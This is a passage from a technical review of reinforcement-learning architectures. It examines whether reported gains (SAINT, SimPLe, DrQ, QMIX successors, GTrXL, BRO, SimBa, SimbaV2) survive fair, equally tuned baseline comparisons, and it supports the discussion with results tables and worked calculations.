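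Landers and colleagues used the block-and-head grid to test sensitivity to the network's shape on the task where SAINT's advantage is small and uncertain, but not on CoNE, where it leads by ten standard errors. A grid on CoNE would have been more informative, because with a lead that large it is easier to see whether a poor choice of blocks or heads reduces it.

### An offline lead that changes with the learning algorithm

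Landers and colleagues also trained SAINT offline on five simulated robot tasks, using recordings from a mixture of partly and fully trained policies. They repeated the comparison with three learning algorithms, BCQ, IQL and AWAC (advantage weighted actor-critic). BCQ and IQL appeared in the study of 162,864 offline policies. AWAC learns to copy recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. The paper prints the averages for AWAC and IQL, and those for BCQ are calculated from its five task scores.

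| Algorithm | SAINT | Autoregressive | Factored | Lead over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 676.5 | 520.5 | 511.0 | 156.0 |
| BCQ | 720.0 | 619.9 | 633.3 | 86.7 |
| IQL | 709.5 | 684.9 | 676.2 | 24.6 |

SAINT came first each time, but its lead was more than six times as large with AWAC as with IQL. Most of the AWAC lead comes from one task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. SAINT averaged 638.6 on it, while both baselines scored about 1. SAINT's standard deviation there was 324.7, about what would result if one run in five failed. Without that task, the lead over the autoregressive policy drops from 156 to about 36.

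The quality of the recordings also matters. In the follow-up, Landers and colleagues trained all three policies with IQL on four of the tasks, using recordings of different quality.

| Recordings from | SAINT | Autoregressive | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policies | 343.0 | 334.7 | 341.8 |
| Partly and fully trained policies | 733.3 | 717.2 | 724.7 |
| The same plus random actions | 438.9 | 395.6 | 388.3 |
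| Fully trained policies | 773.1 | 770.3 | 778.1 |

SAINT had a clear lead only on the most varied recordings, and much of that lead came from a four-legged walker. On recordings from fully trained policies, the factored policy scored slightly higher. This makes sense if SAINT is good at finding effective combinations of sub-actions, because copying an expert requires less of that search. In a maze with 5 to 15 actuators, all three methods scored about 99, so the task was too easy to reveal any difference between them.

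On the simulated dog, Landers and colleagues varied the number of options for each of the 38 sub-actions. With three options, SAINT beat the autoregressive policy by 635.1 to 526.5. With 30 options, and so a far larger action space, its lead almost disappeared: the scores were 562.5 and 557.4, with standard deviations of 88.7 and 66.0. SAINT's lead in CoNE generally grew with the size of the action space, but that space was enlarged by adding sub-actions, which, unlike adding options, creates more dependencies to learn.

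The follow-up also casts some doubt on whether attention is necessary. Its new method trains a transformer to fill in missing sub-actions in the recordings, freezes it, and then trains the policy on top of it. In one test, the researchers trained a plain network without attention to imitate the frozen transformer's outputs. A policy built on this plain network averaged 748.8 on the mixed recordings from partly and fully trained policies, compared with 733.3 for SAINT. The final policy therefore worked well without a transformer, although one was still needed to train the plain network.

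Even the claim that SAINT learns faster depends on the comparison. In the traffic task, SAINT reached the factored policy's final return in 28% of the time the factored policy took for its whole training run. But the factored policy may have come close to that return much earlier, which this calculation doesn't account for. The follow-up used a fairer measure, timing every method to 95% of the factored policy's final score over all four kinds of recordings. The factored policy took 558 minutes in total and SAINT took 845. These are offline tasks with a different learning algorithm, so SAINT may still be faster on traffic.

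### One set of hyperparameters for every network

The traffic experiments use the same PPO code and hyperparameters for SAINT and the factored and autoregressive baselines, and there is a good case for doing so. Shared code rules out differences between PPO implementations, and shared hyperparameters stop researchers from tuning their own method while leaving the baselines at their defaults.

But the shared values may suit one network better than another. If the researchers chose them while developing SAINT, they tuned it unintentionally. We can't detect such an advantage from the grid because it leaves out the learning rate, which mattered far more than blocks or heads in the transformer sweep by Omi and colleagues.

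The finger task suggests how much this can matter. The factored policy scored 1.0 with AWAC, but the same kind of policy scored 841.2 with IQL on the same recordings. The architecture can clearly do the task, so the failure must come from the training. Landers and colleagues got a similar score of 1.2 with AWAC in the follow-up, so the failure was not a chance result of five seeds. This can count in SAINT's favour, because a network that usually trains well under settings where its competitors fail is useful in practice. But a modest search over AWAC's hyperparameters might have fixed the baselines and removed most of SAINT's largest offline lead.

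On the traffic task, a much smaller improvement would change the result. Autoregressive PPO would need to improve by 1.8% to match the weakest SAINT configuration and by 4.6% to match the SAINT average. Landers and colleagues estimate that careful tuning could improve SAINT by 5–10%. If tuning improved autoregressive PPO by even 5%, its return would rise to about −13,296, slightly above the SAINT average of −13,358. The researchers tried twelve configurations of SAINT in this comparison and report one of each baseline.

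## Which reported gains shrank when the baselines were treated equally?

Tuning autoregressive PPO as thoroughly as SAINT would show how much of SAINT's lead on traffic comes from the architecture. Researchers have run similar checks on several other published gains, some of which shrank or disappeared. These cases are not a random sample, because checks that confirm the original gain attract less attention.

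Three faults can weaken a baseline comparison. An untuned baseline runs with settings that suit another task or data budget. An omitted baseline is never run, often because researchers assume that a newer method has superseded it. Unequal implementations differ in ways unrelated to the idea under test, such as the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Each fault needs its own remedy. Retuning one baseline, for example, can't show whether a simpler method that nobody ran would have done better.

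Patterson and colleagues use Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, to show the effect of an untuned baseline. In their imagined example, a researcher compares a new, simple Q-learning method with a downloaded copy of DQN, whose default settings come from another task. The new method looks much better. But when Patterson and colleagues retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, it improved so much that the claim that the new method was better no longer held. Uneven tuning can also affect large comparisons, as when IQL overtook BCQ after Omi and colleagues tuned both.

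Baselines can be poorly tuned without dishonesty, because researchers know their own method far better than the competing ones. Patterson and colleagues suggest testing on tasks where the baseline's inventors have already reported good results, since the inventors had a strong incentive to tune it well there.

### Rainbow with 100,000 interactions

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning). SimPLe is a whole method rather than an architecture, but it led to one of the best-documented disputes over a baseline. It trains a network to predict the next image and reward of a game, then uses PPO to train an agent inside this simulated game. The agent plays 6,400 steps of the real game, practises for at least 800,000 simulated steps, and repeats the cycle 15 times, for a total of about 100,000 real steps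 and 15.2 million simulated ones.

The main competitor was Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, including a dueling network and learning targets that span several steps. Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe learned from less data than a "highly tuned" Rainbow on almost all of 26 games. On more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score, and on Freeway more than ten times as many. But they had tuned Rainbow to perform well at one million steps, ten times the budget of the main comparison.

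van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adapted Rainbow to the smaller budget. This version is DER, the data-efficient Rainbow that later studies used as a baseline. They changed three settings:

| Setting | Original Rainbow | DER |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps per network update | 4 | 1 |
| Steps of real reward in each learning target | 3 | 20 |
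| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |

The original settings allow about 20,000 updates in 100,000 steps, and the new ones allow about 98,000. The longer targets also carry reward information back to earlier states faster.

DER matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games. That count alone is weak evidence that DER is better, since two equally good methods would split 26 games at least that unevenly about 17% of the time. Still, these results undermined the claim that SimPLe needed far less data.

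van Hasselt and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a close contest. Rainbow stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. A perfect simulator that starts only from states the agent has visited, and runs for one step, would produce the same training data as this store. An imperfect simulator used in that way should not do better. SimPLe usually simulates 50 steps at a time, so the argument does not rule out an advantage for it.

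Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, retuned Rainbow independently and made eight updates per real step instead of one every four. This version beat the Rainbow of Kaiser and colleagues on all 26 games and split the games evenly with SimPLe, 13 to 13. Four games show how much the picture varied:

| Game | Rainbow (Kaiser and colleagues) | SimPLe | Rainbow (Kielak) |
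|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.1 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| Hero | 2,676 | 2,657 | 6,459 |
| Pong | −19.5 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| Crazy Climber | 12,558 | 62,584 | 21,328 |

SimPLe lost to the retuned Rainbow on Freeway, which had been its best case, but kept a large lead on Crazy Climber. The overall winner depends on whether the median or the mean is used. On a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%, the retuned Rainbow has a median of 20% and SimPLe 10%, recalculated from Kielak's table. SimPLe has the higher mean, 37% to Rainbow's 29%, because it did extremely well on a few games.

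Kaiser and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that van Hasselt and colleagues had used SimPLe's scores from the first draft, and that the scores had since improved. With the newer scores, SimPLe was ahead of each retuned Rainbow on 13 games and behind on 13. They accepted that the methods were on a par, so SimPLe no longer had a data advantage over a well-tuned Rainbow. According to Kielak, SimPLe also took more than three weeks to train on 100,000 steps, while the retuned Rainbow took less than a day.

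Kielak attributes SimPLe's apparent gain to its extra network updates rather than its simulator, and a second comparison supports this. Episodic Backward Update, which replays whole episodes from end to start, had beaten standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but it won on only 14 when Kielak let DQN update its network at every step. The evidence is not conclusive, because Kielak also shortened the period of random exploration and changed other settings in both retuned agents.

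The choice of games may have favored SimPLe and Rainbow, the two original competitors. Kaiser and colleagues kept only games on which at least one of them did better than random play within 100,000 steps. These games became the Atari 100k benchmark, so success on the excluded games doesn't count toward a method's score.

### Networks that were too wide

A default width can be a poor setting too. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that first explore without a task, earning rewards for things like reaching unfamiliar states. They then have 100,000 steps to learn a task, such as making a simulated walker run. The paper's addition, Self-Reference, retrieves relevant past experience and uses attention to combine it with the agent's current observation.

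Zhao and colleagues compared ten existing methods with and without the addition, on 12 tasks with eight seeds each. The standard benchmark code used networks 1,024 units wide, but they found that 256 units worked better for every method except MOSS, which got slightly worse. The baselines' interquartile mean rose by 25% on average, and their average shortfall below an expert's score fell by 55%.

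Self-Reference raised the interquartile mean by only 5% on average. If the 5% and the 25% are both relative gains, comparing the new method at width 256 with the old ones at width 1,024 would have shown a gain of about 31% (1.25 × 1.05 = 1.31), mostly from the difference in width. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by using width 256 for every method.

The narrower networks also change how the older methods compare. Disagreement, an exploration method from 2019, had a higher mean return than CIC on ten of the 12 tasks and than MOSS on ten. CIC and MOSS both date from 2022, and the papers introducing them had reported much lower scores for the older methods. Several of the new differences are smaller than their standard errors, so they do not establish that Disagreement is better, but they make it doubtful that CIC or MOSS clearly improves on it on these tasks.

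Width may not explain all of the improvement, because Zhao and colleagues also halved the batch size, from 1,024 to 512. Using a single width for all methods is also not perfectly fair to MOSS, which they suggest needs a larger network because it learns two kinds of behaviour. The change therefore worked against a method they had developed themselves. Tuning the width separately for each method would have been fairer still.

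### The missing dueling network

DrQ trains a dueling network to play Atari games using randomly altered copies of the screen images. The paper that introduced it reported that DrQ scored 82% higher than DER and 35% higher than Kielak's Rainbow, but did not report the dueling network's score without the altered images. Korkmaz (2026) ran that baseline in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*.

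The dueling network dates from 2016. The standard DQN network produces one estimate of Q for each action. The dueling network splits its final layers into two branches, one for the value of the state, V(s), and one for a number A(s, a) for each action. It then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max over a′ of A(s, a′).

If V is 50 and the second branch gives 3, 1 and −2 for three actions, subtracting the highest value leaves 0, −2 and −5, so the estimates of Q are 50, 48 and 45. Without the subtraction, the network could add 10 to V and subtract 10 from every output of the second branch without changing Q, so the two branches would have no fixed meaning. Splitting the network can reduce the data it needs when the choice of action matters little, because experience with one action improves the estimate of V that all the actions share.

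Korkmaz trained the dueling network and six other methods with 100,000 interactions on the 26 games. Three of the others (C51, QR-DQN and IQN) estimate the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. Methods of this kind had done best at the usual budget of 200 million frames. Double Q-learning reduces the upward bias in DQN's targets, and prioritized replay trains more often on some past experiences than on others. The scores are percentages of the gap between the scores of random play and a human tester.

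| Method | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 23.0 | 29.2 | 7.6 |
| C51 | 9.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| Double Q-learning | 9.2 | 31.7 | 3.4 |
| Prioritized replay | 8.4 | 27.9 | 2.7 |
| QR-DQN | 8.2 | 21.7 | 1.9 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| DQN | 4.8 | 15.4 | 0.3 |

The dueling network's median was 11% below the score in the original DrQ paper and 15% above the score of a later DrQ implementation by Agarwal and colleagues. Most of DrQ's reported 82% lead over DER therefore disappears when the dueling network is the baseline. The 82% figure is correct as a comparison with DER, but it does not measure the benefit of altering the images.

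These percentages imply medians of about 26% for the original DrQ and 20% for the later version. The two versions thus differ more from each other than either does from the dueling network, so it is hard to tell whether the altered images help at all. A better test would train one program with and without them, using the same seeds.

The evidence for the dueling network is also less one-sided than its median suggests. It came third on the mean, although its gap to the leader is only about 1.2 standard errors. Agarwal and colleagues had found the median unreliable on this benchmark unless each method had dozens of runs. Korkmaz also gave every method the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, which were chosen for an agent with a dueling network and so may suit that network better than C51 or IQN. Like C51 and IQN, Kielak's Rainbow learns a distribution of returns, and with settings for this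 budget its median was about 20%, roughly twice C51's. Rainbow has other improvements, but the comparison suggests that C51's low score may partly reflect poor tuning.

### Can a ranking reverse as the data grow?

Korkmaz argues that researchers left out the dueling network because they assumed the best methods at 200 million frames would also be best at 100,000 steps. A theorem about regret in the paper shows how the ranking can change. Regret is the total reward an agent loses over K episodes by not following the best policy from the start.

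The theorem assumes that every episode has the same fixed number of steps, H, and that later rewards are not discounted. The agent estimates Q as a weighted sum of d fixed features. The inherent Bellman error, I, measures how badly such sums can fit the learning targets. An earlier result, from 2020, established that the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee in this setting is roughly

H × (d√K + √d × I × K),

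leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning d weights, and it grows slowly with more episodes. The second is the cost of using features that cannot represent the task exactly, and it grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Suppose a small set of 25 features has an error of 0.02 and a large set of 100 features has an error of 0.001. For one step per episode, the formula gives these regrets:

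| Episodes | 25 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5,000 + 4,000 = 9,000 | 20,000 + 400 = 20,400 |
| 4,000,000 | 50,000 + 400,000 = 450,000 | 200,000 + 40,000 = 240,000 |

The small set does better at first because it has fewer weights to learn. The large set overtakes it at about 700,000 episodes, when the small set's errors have built up.

The theorem generalizes this. For any large feature set, one can choose a somewhat smaller set, two error levels and two thresholds for K such that the smaller set has lower guaranteed regret when K is below the first threshold, and the large set does when K is above the second. The factor separating them grows with the number of features. The proof for small budgets also requires K to be at least on the order of d², so it does not cover the first few episodes.

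The proof that rankings can reverse is sound, but it doesn't explain the Atari results. The theorem keeps features fixed, whereas neural networks learn their own, and it compares worst cases over two families of tasks with the same transitions, not two networks on one game. Korkmaz also did not measure d or I for the dueling network or C51, so treating C51 as the larger model is an analogy. Korkmaz goes too far in concluding that performance with plentiful data carries no relevant information about performance with little data, because a ranking that sometimes reverses can still be informative.

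Small models do not always perform best early in training, either. In tests by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, DER's quarter-width network performed worst at the small training budget and best at the large one.

### QMIX and its successors

Unequal implementation details distorted the results in a series of papers on tasks where several agents share one reward but each sees only part of the environment. QMIX, introduced in 2018, gives agent i its own estimate Qᵢ of the value of each of its actions. During training, a mixing network combines the estimates for the chosen actions into one value for the team, Q_tot.

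The mixing network is monotonic, so raising any Qᵢ never lowers Q_tot. QMIX ensures this by taking the absolute value of the mixing weights, so none of them is negative. Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest Qᵢ, and together these choices maximize Q_tot. Without this property, a team of ten agents with ten actions each might have to compare ten billion joint actions.

The constraint rules out some tasks. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two agents and these payoffs:

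| | Second agent: action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: action 0 | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| Action 1 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent should prefer action 0 if its partner chooses 0, and avoid it otherwise. A monotonic network can't represent this because it has to rank the first agent's actions the same way whatever the partner does. As a result, QMIX may end up with a payoff of 0 instead of 12.

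Several later methods relaxed or removed the constraint and had higher reported scores than QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles. But the published results conflicted. QPLEX beat QMIX in the paper that introduced QPLEX and lost to it in another. Hu and colleagues found that the implementations also differed in their optimizers, learning targets, batch sizes and exploration schedules.

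Tuning these details for each map raised QMIX's win rate from 0% to 100% on the corridor map, from 3% to 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and from 0% to 93% on 6h_vs_8z. On corridor, replacing the RMSProp optimizer with Adam was enough to turn failure into success. On 6h_vs_8z, making the exploration period five times as long raised the win rate by 38 points, but doubling it again made training collapse.

Hu and colleagues then searched the same kinds of settings for every method on two maps and used each method's best general configuration everywhere. The table gives median win rates on three of the hardest maps, and its last column gives a new average over all nine StarCraft maps in the comparison.

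| Method | Constraint | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 6h_vs_8z | corridor | Nine-map average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Strong | 75% | 84% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Qatten | Strong | 62% | 82% | 100% | 92.7% |
| QPLEX | Medium | 68% | 78% | 96% | 91.9% |
| VDN | Very strong | 43% | 87% | 98% | 90.4% |
| WQMIX | Weak | 56% | 75% | 96% | 89.8% |
| LICA | None | 0% | 4% | 0% | 24.1% |

VDN is older than QMIX and simply adds up the agents' estimates. Hu and colleagues also report an average that includes a game in which predators must catch prey together. QMIX had the highest score on that average too, at 94.9%.

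The successors' advantage over QMIX disappeared, but there is much weaker evidence that QMIX is better than all of them. The first five methods are within five points of one another, and each win rate is a median of five runs. Much of QMIX's lead comes from one map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Without it, QMIX averages 96.8%, Qatten 96.5% and VDN 96.4%.

LICA's collapse should also be interpreted cautiously, because Hu and colleagues shrank its critic from about 29.7 million parameters to 0.39 million. They also reduced QPLEX's mixing network from 476,000 parameters to 152,000, and its attention heads from ten to four. Smaller networks make the comparison fairer to QMIX, whose mixing network has only 41,000 parameters, but a method designed around a large critic may perform worse with a small one.

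Hu and colleagues tested the constraint more directly. They took two actor-critic methods that do not need a monotonic network to choose actions, and trained each with and without the absolute values on its mixing weights. Both learned faster with the constraint. They attribute this to the constraint excluding many useless combinations of weights. This is better evidence for the architecture than the table, because the rest of each method stayed the same.

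The successors still have a reasonable defence, because they were designed for tasks that QMIX cannot represent. StarCraft rewards a team for damage, kills and victories, and most of that credit can be divided among the agents without conflict, so a more flexible network has little room to help. Hu and colleagues agree that methods with a looser constraint may suit tasks where agents' interests do conflict. They also got QMIX to choose the payoff of 12 in the two-agent example by changing the penalty from −12 to −0.5. This fix works only if the designer can change the rewards and already knows which penalties cause the problem.

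### When several faults occur together

The 2018 paper that introduced SAC reported a large lead over DDPG on HalfCheetah, with five runs per method. Patterson and colleagues repeated that comparison with 30 runs per method and found that the baseline was untuned and that implementation details differed between the methods.

When Patterson and colleagues followed the SAC paper's description, they got a lower average than the published one. Examples in the paper's code began with 10,000 random actions, a step the paper did not mention. Adding this step brought the average close to the published figure, but the runs still varied more than the published ones. Patterson and colleagues got the closest match by keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds, which they call bad practice and did only to reproduce the curves. The match does not prove that the published curves came from selected seeds.

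The DDPG baseline also had problems. Its code probably wrongly treated time limits as true endings. Patterson and colleagues used settings that other researchers had tuned for DDPG and replaced the random noise it adds to its actions with a simpler kind. When neither method used the 10,000 random actions, DDPG was at least competitive with SAC and probably better. Adding the random actions improved both.

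The original paper could hardly have accounted for the better noise, since the evidence for it appeared in the same year. The repeat also covers only one task, so SAC may still have a real advantage on others.

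## Which architecture gains have held up under wider tests?

Some architecture gains have held up much better than SimPLe's data advantage or the leads of QMIX's successors. In the best-supported cases, researchers tested the older network over the same range of settings or sizes as the new one. Later experiments have mostly confirmed these gains, but often traced them to a simpler cause than the one first proposed.

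### A transformer that begins by reacting

By 2019 transformers had overtaken LSTMs in language modelling. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary of the past from one step to the next. Reinforcement-learning agents that needed a memory still used LSTMs, because agents that used transformers instead often did no better than random play. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an explanation for this failure and a way to fix it.

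The original transformer applies layer normalization after each addition. This operation subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. If x is the input to a block, the block computes

y = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x)), then LayerNorm(y + FeedForward(y)).

Twelve blocks therefore rescale the signal 24 times on its way to the policy. Parisotto and colleagues normalized only the input to each layer:

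y = x + ReLU(Attention(LayerNorm(x))), then y + ReLU(FeedForward(LayerNorm(y))).

Now x can travel unchanged from the first block to the last. If the attention and feed-forward layers start with outputs near zero, the untrained network passes the current observation almost directly to the policy. The agent can then learn to react to what it sees before it learns to use its memory. In a maze, for example, it has to learn to walk before it can benefit from remembering where it has been.

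Parisotto and colleagues' full design, GTrXL (Gated Transformer-XL), also replaces each addition with a gate. The best gate computes (1 − z) × x + z × h, where x is the input, h is a candidate signal and z is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each component. A bias of 2 in the formula for z makes z about 0.12 at the start of training. In a network with four blocks and eight gates, about 36% of the input would then pass straight through (0.88⁸), compared with 0.4% with a bias of 0 (0.5⁸). They trained such a network ten times with each bias, and it learned much faster with a bias of 2. This supports their explanation, because only the gates' starting value differed.

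The main comparison ran for 10 billion steps on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, with six to eight runs per network. On the scale below, random play scores 0 and a human scores 100.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Score ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.25 | 99.3 ± 1.0 |
| Standard Transformer-XL | 28.6 | 5.0 ± 0.2 |
| With moved normalization | 28.6 | 107.0 ± 1.2 |
| GTrXL | 66.4 | 117.6 ± 0.3 |
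| Narrower GTrXL | 22.4 | 111.5 ± 0.6 |

Moving the normalization accounts for 102 of the 113 points between the standard transformer and GTrXL. The gates added the other 11 but more than doubled the number of parameters. The narrower GTrXL still beat the ungated network by 4.5 points, about three standard errors, so size does not explain the whole benefit of the gates. Not every kind of gate helped, and a network with gates that scaled only the input scored 51, far below the LSTM.

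The LSTM baseline had less than half as many parameters as the smallest transformer, so the table does not show how a larger LSTM would have done. But Parisotto and colleagues gave the LSTM an advantage by limiting one of its hyperparameters to a narrower range, where it had done better in early tests.

### The same 25 draws for every network

The sensitivity test used Memory Maze, in which the agent has to find an apple and then return to it from random places. Parisotto and colleagues drew 25 sets of hyperparameters and used the same sets for five networks, with a random seed for each run. They plotted each network's 25 returns, sorted from best to worst, at 0.5, 1 and 2 billion steps. A high, flat curve means the network does well under most settings.

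GTrXL reached human performance within 2 billion steps in ten of its 25 runs, and no other network did. If GTrXL and one of its competitors had been equally likely to succeed, all ten successes would have been GTrXL's only about once in 3,100 times.

They also counted the runs in which the training loss diverged:

| Network | Diverged runs |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0% |
| Standard Transformer-XL | 0% |
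| With moved normalization | 16% |
| With a simpler gate on each layer's output | 12% |
| GTrXL | 0% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than the sorted returns. The standard transformer never diverged here, yet it learned almost nothing on DMLab-30, so a stable loss does not mean the agent is learning. Also, 16% is only four runs, and two equally stable networks would split four failures this unevenly about 11% of the time.

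This conclusion depends on the sweeps of the other networks. If only GTrXL had been swept, its good returns across 25 settings might have meant that the maze was easy or the settings mild, but the other networks did worse with the same settings. The sorted curves also let a reader compare the networks' best results and their typical results to see whether GTrXL's lead depends on careful tuning. The SAINT grid does not allow this comparison, because Landers and colleagues swept only SAINT.

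The test was still narrow. It varied three hyperparameters, all of which limit how far an update can move the policy, over hundredfold, twofold and eightfold ranges. The learning rate, depth and width stayed fixed. Each setting was run only once, so the curves don't separate the effect of the setting from that of the seed. All the curves come from a single task.

Later work supports moving the normalization more directly than it supports the gates. SimBa, a plain network without attention, places its normalization the same way and has done well on dozens of tasks. Melo's results on weight initialization also suggest that the start of training matters, at least on some tasks.

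### Critics that improve with size

Enlarging a reinforcement-learning network has often made it perform worse. When researchers design a network to benefit from size, their claim is about how it performs across a sweep of sizes, so the older network has to go through the same sweep.

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, which extends SAC with a large critic. The critic applies layer normalization after every dense layer except the output layer and has shortcuts around pairs of layers. BRO also penalizes large weights, periodically resets all the network's parameters, and explores actions whose value might be higher than currently estimated.

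Nauman and colleagues tested five critic sizes, from 0.55 to 26 million parameters, at five replay ratios (network updates per step of experience), from 1 to 15, with ten seeds per combination. Performance rose with both critic size and replay ratio, but levelled off at about 5 million parameters. A 26-million-parameter critic with one update per step outperformed a small critic with 15 updates per step, and took a third of the time.

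The tests also included enlarged versions of two older critics, a plain one and one with spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input. All three critics used the rest of the BRO algorithm, and the new one benefited most from size. On tasks with a simulated dog, it reached a return of 764, compared with 167 for the plain critic and 74 for the spectral one. The plain critic's average value estimate was about 120,000, although an episode on these tasks cannot return more than 1,000. Bootstrapping can cause this kind of runaway error. But the spectral critic had the lowest return even though its average estimate was only 154, so controlling overestimation was not enough.

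The new critic also did poorly when Nauman and colleagues put it into ordinary SAC, so the gain depends on both the network and the algorithm. BRO's full evaluation covered 40 tasks, chosen because earlier methods had fallen furthest short on them, so its average gain is probably larger than it would be on typical tasks.

SimBa needs fewer changes to the algorithm. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, combined three components:

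- A running normalization of the observations, which subtracts the mean of each input seen so far and divides by its standard deviation.
- Blocks that compute x + MLP(LayerNorm(x)), where MLP is a pair of dense layers. As in GTrXL, x has an unobstructed path through the network.
- A final layer normalization before the output.

On three humanoid tasks, SAC with SimBa improved as the networks grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters, while SAC with plain networks got worse. Lee and colleagues then compared four critics on the hardest dog and humanoid tasks, with five seeds. They normalized observations the same way for all four, so observation normalization could not explain the differences. SimBa improved most with size, BRO's critic and the spectral critic also improved, and the plain critic did not.

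BRO's critic thus performed better inside SAC when it was larger, although Nauman and colleagues had found it weak there. Normalizing the observations may explain the difference, but the two groups also used different code and tasks.

A test of the components supports the same conclusion. Compared with the plain network, adding shortcuts raised the return by 50 points and adding layer normalization raised it by 150, but the full design raised it by 550. The remaining 350 points must come from the other components or from interactions between components. Lee and colleagues got little or no benefit when they replaced the running normalization of observations with layer or batch normalization. Engstrom and colleagues had already listed observation normalization among the code details behind PPO's apparent lead over TRPO. Some of the apparent gain from a new architecture may therefore come from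 observation normalization, which any network could use.

*Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of legged robots, compares SimBa with plain networks that have no observation normalization. The paper cautions that this comparison does not isolate the effect of normalization.

The gain also depends on the algorithm and on whether network size is held fixed. Replacing plain networks with SimBa added 570 points to SAC and 480 to DDPG, but 170 to TD-MPC2. For TD-MPC2, Lee and colleagues replaced only the encoder and kept the number of parameters the same, so the 170 points better indicate what the structure contributes at a fixed size, although they come from three seeds.

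Lee and colleagues attribute SimBa's success to a bias towards simple functions, which they measure in networks with random starting weights. Among the four critics, those with a stronger bias benefited more from being made larger. Four networks are too few to establish that the bias is the cause, especially since the successful ones share several components.

### SimbaV2 on 57 tasks

In SimBa, the weights can grow during training, which changes the effect of the learning rate. If a weight vector grows from length 1 to length 10, an update of the same size turns it only about a tenth as far. SimBa's sequel, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), therefore rescales the weight vectors to length 1 after every update. It also rescales the signals between layers to length 1.

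Rescaling an observation to unit length normally erases its magnitude, because (1, 0) and (2, 0) both become (1, 0). SimbaV2 appends a constant, 3 by default, before rescaling. The two observations then become about (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83), so the network receives different inputs for them.

The table gives average scores for SAC and three methods built on it, with at most two updates per step. Each group of tasks has its own scale, where scores near 1 are generally good.

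| Tasks | SAC | BRO | SimBa | SimbaV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (5) | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| DeepMind Control, easier (21) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DeepMind Control, hard (7) | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MyoSuite (10) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| HumanoidBench (14) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| All (57) | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

BRO stayed ahead of SAC on both MuJoCo and HumanoidBench. This is useful outside evidence for BRO, because its original evaluation included neither benchmark and a competing group made the comparison. But the three newer methods are almost level on the 28 DeepMind Control tasks, so SimbaV2's lead over SimBa comes almost entirely from the other 29 tasks.

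Lee and colleagues also widened the critics of both SimBa and SimbaV2, the latter from 0.3 to 17.8 million parameters. On the seven hard DeepMind Control tasks, both improved with size. On five hard HumanoidBench tasks, they performed similarly at the smallest size, but SimBa stopped improving as its critic grew, while SimbaV2 kept improving.

Not all of SimbaV2's lead belongs to the architecture. It also rescales rewards and trains its critic to predict a distribution of returns, both of which are changes to the learning algorithm. Lee and colleagues removed its components separately, with three seeds:

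| Version | Average over 57 tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Full SimbaV2 | 0.892 ± 0.032 |
| No rescaling of the observation to length 1 | 0.809 ± 0.059 |
| No appended constant | 0.810 ± 0.061 |
| Squared-error loss instead of a predicted distribution | 0.846 ± 0.062 |
| No reward scaling | 0.852 ± 0.042 |
| No learning-rate decay | 0.863 ± 0.064 |

No single removal brings the score down to SimBa's 0.780. The two changes to the input have the largest effects, and only their effects are clearly larger than the uncertainty. The intervals are probably too wide for comparing versions, because they include differences between tasks that would largely cancel in a task-by-task comparison.

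Later work has kept the general idea but changed the details. *V-Simba* (2026), a version for agents that see images, prevents weight growth with an ordinary penalty on large weights, so exact rescaling may not be essential. It keeps the reward scaling and the distributional critic. *Momba* (2026) applies SimbaV2's normalization to tasks with several rewards at once. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that leaving out many of the connections is a simpler way to make networks larger, and is enough to go beyond designs like SimBa.

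### Experts that turned out to be unnecessary

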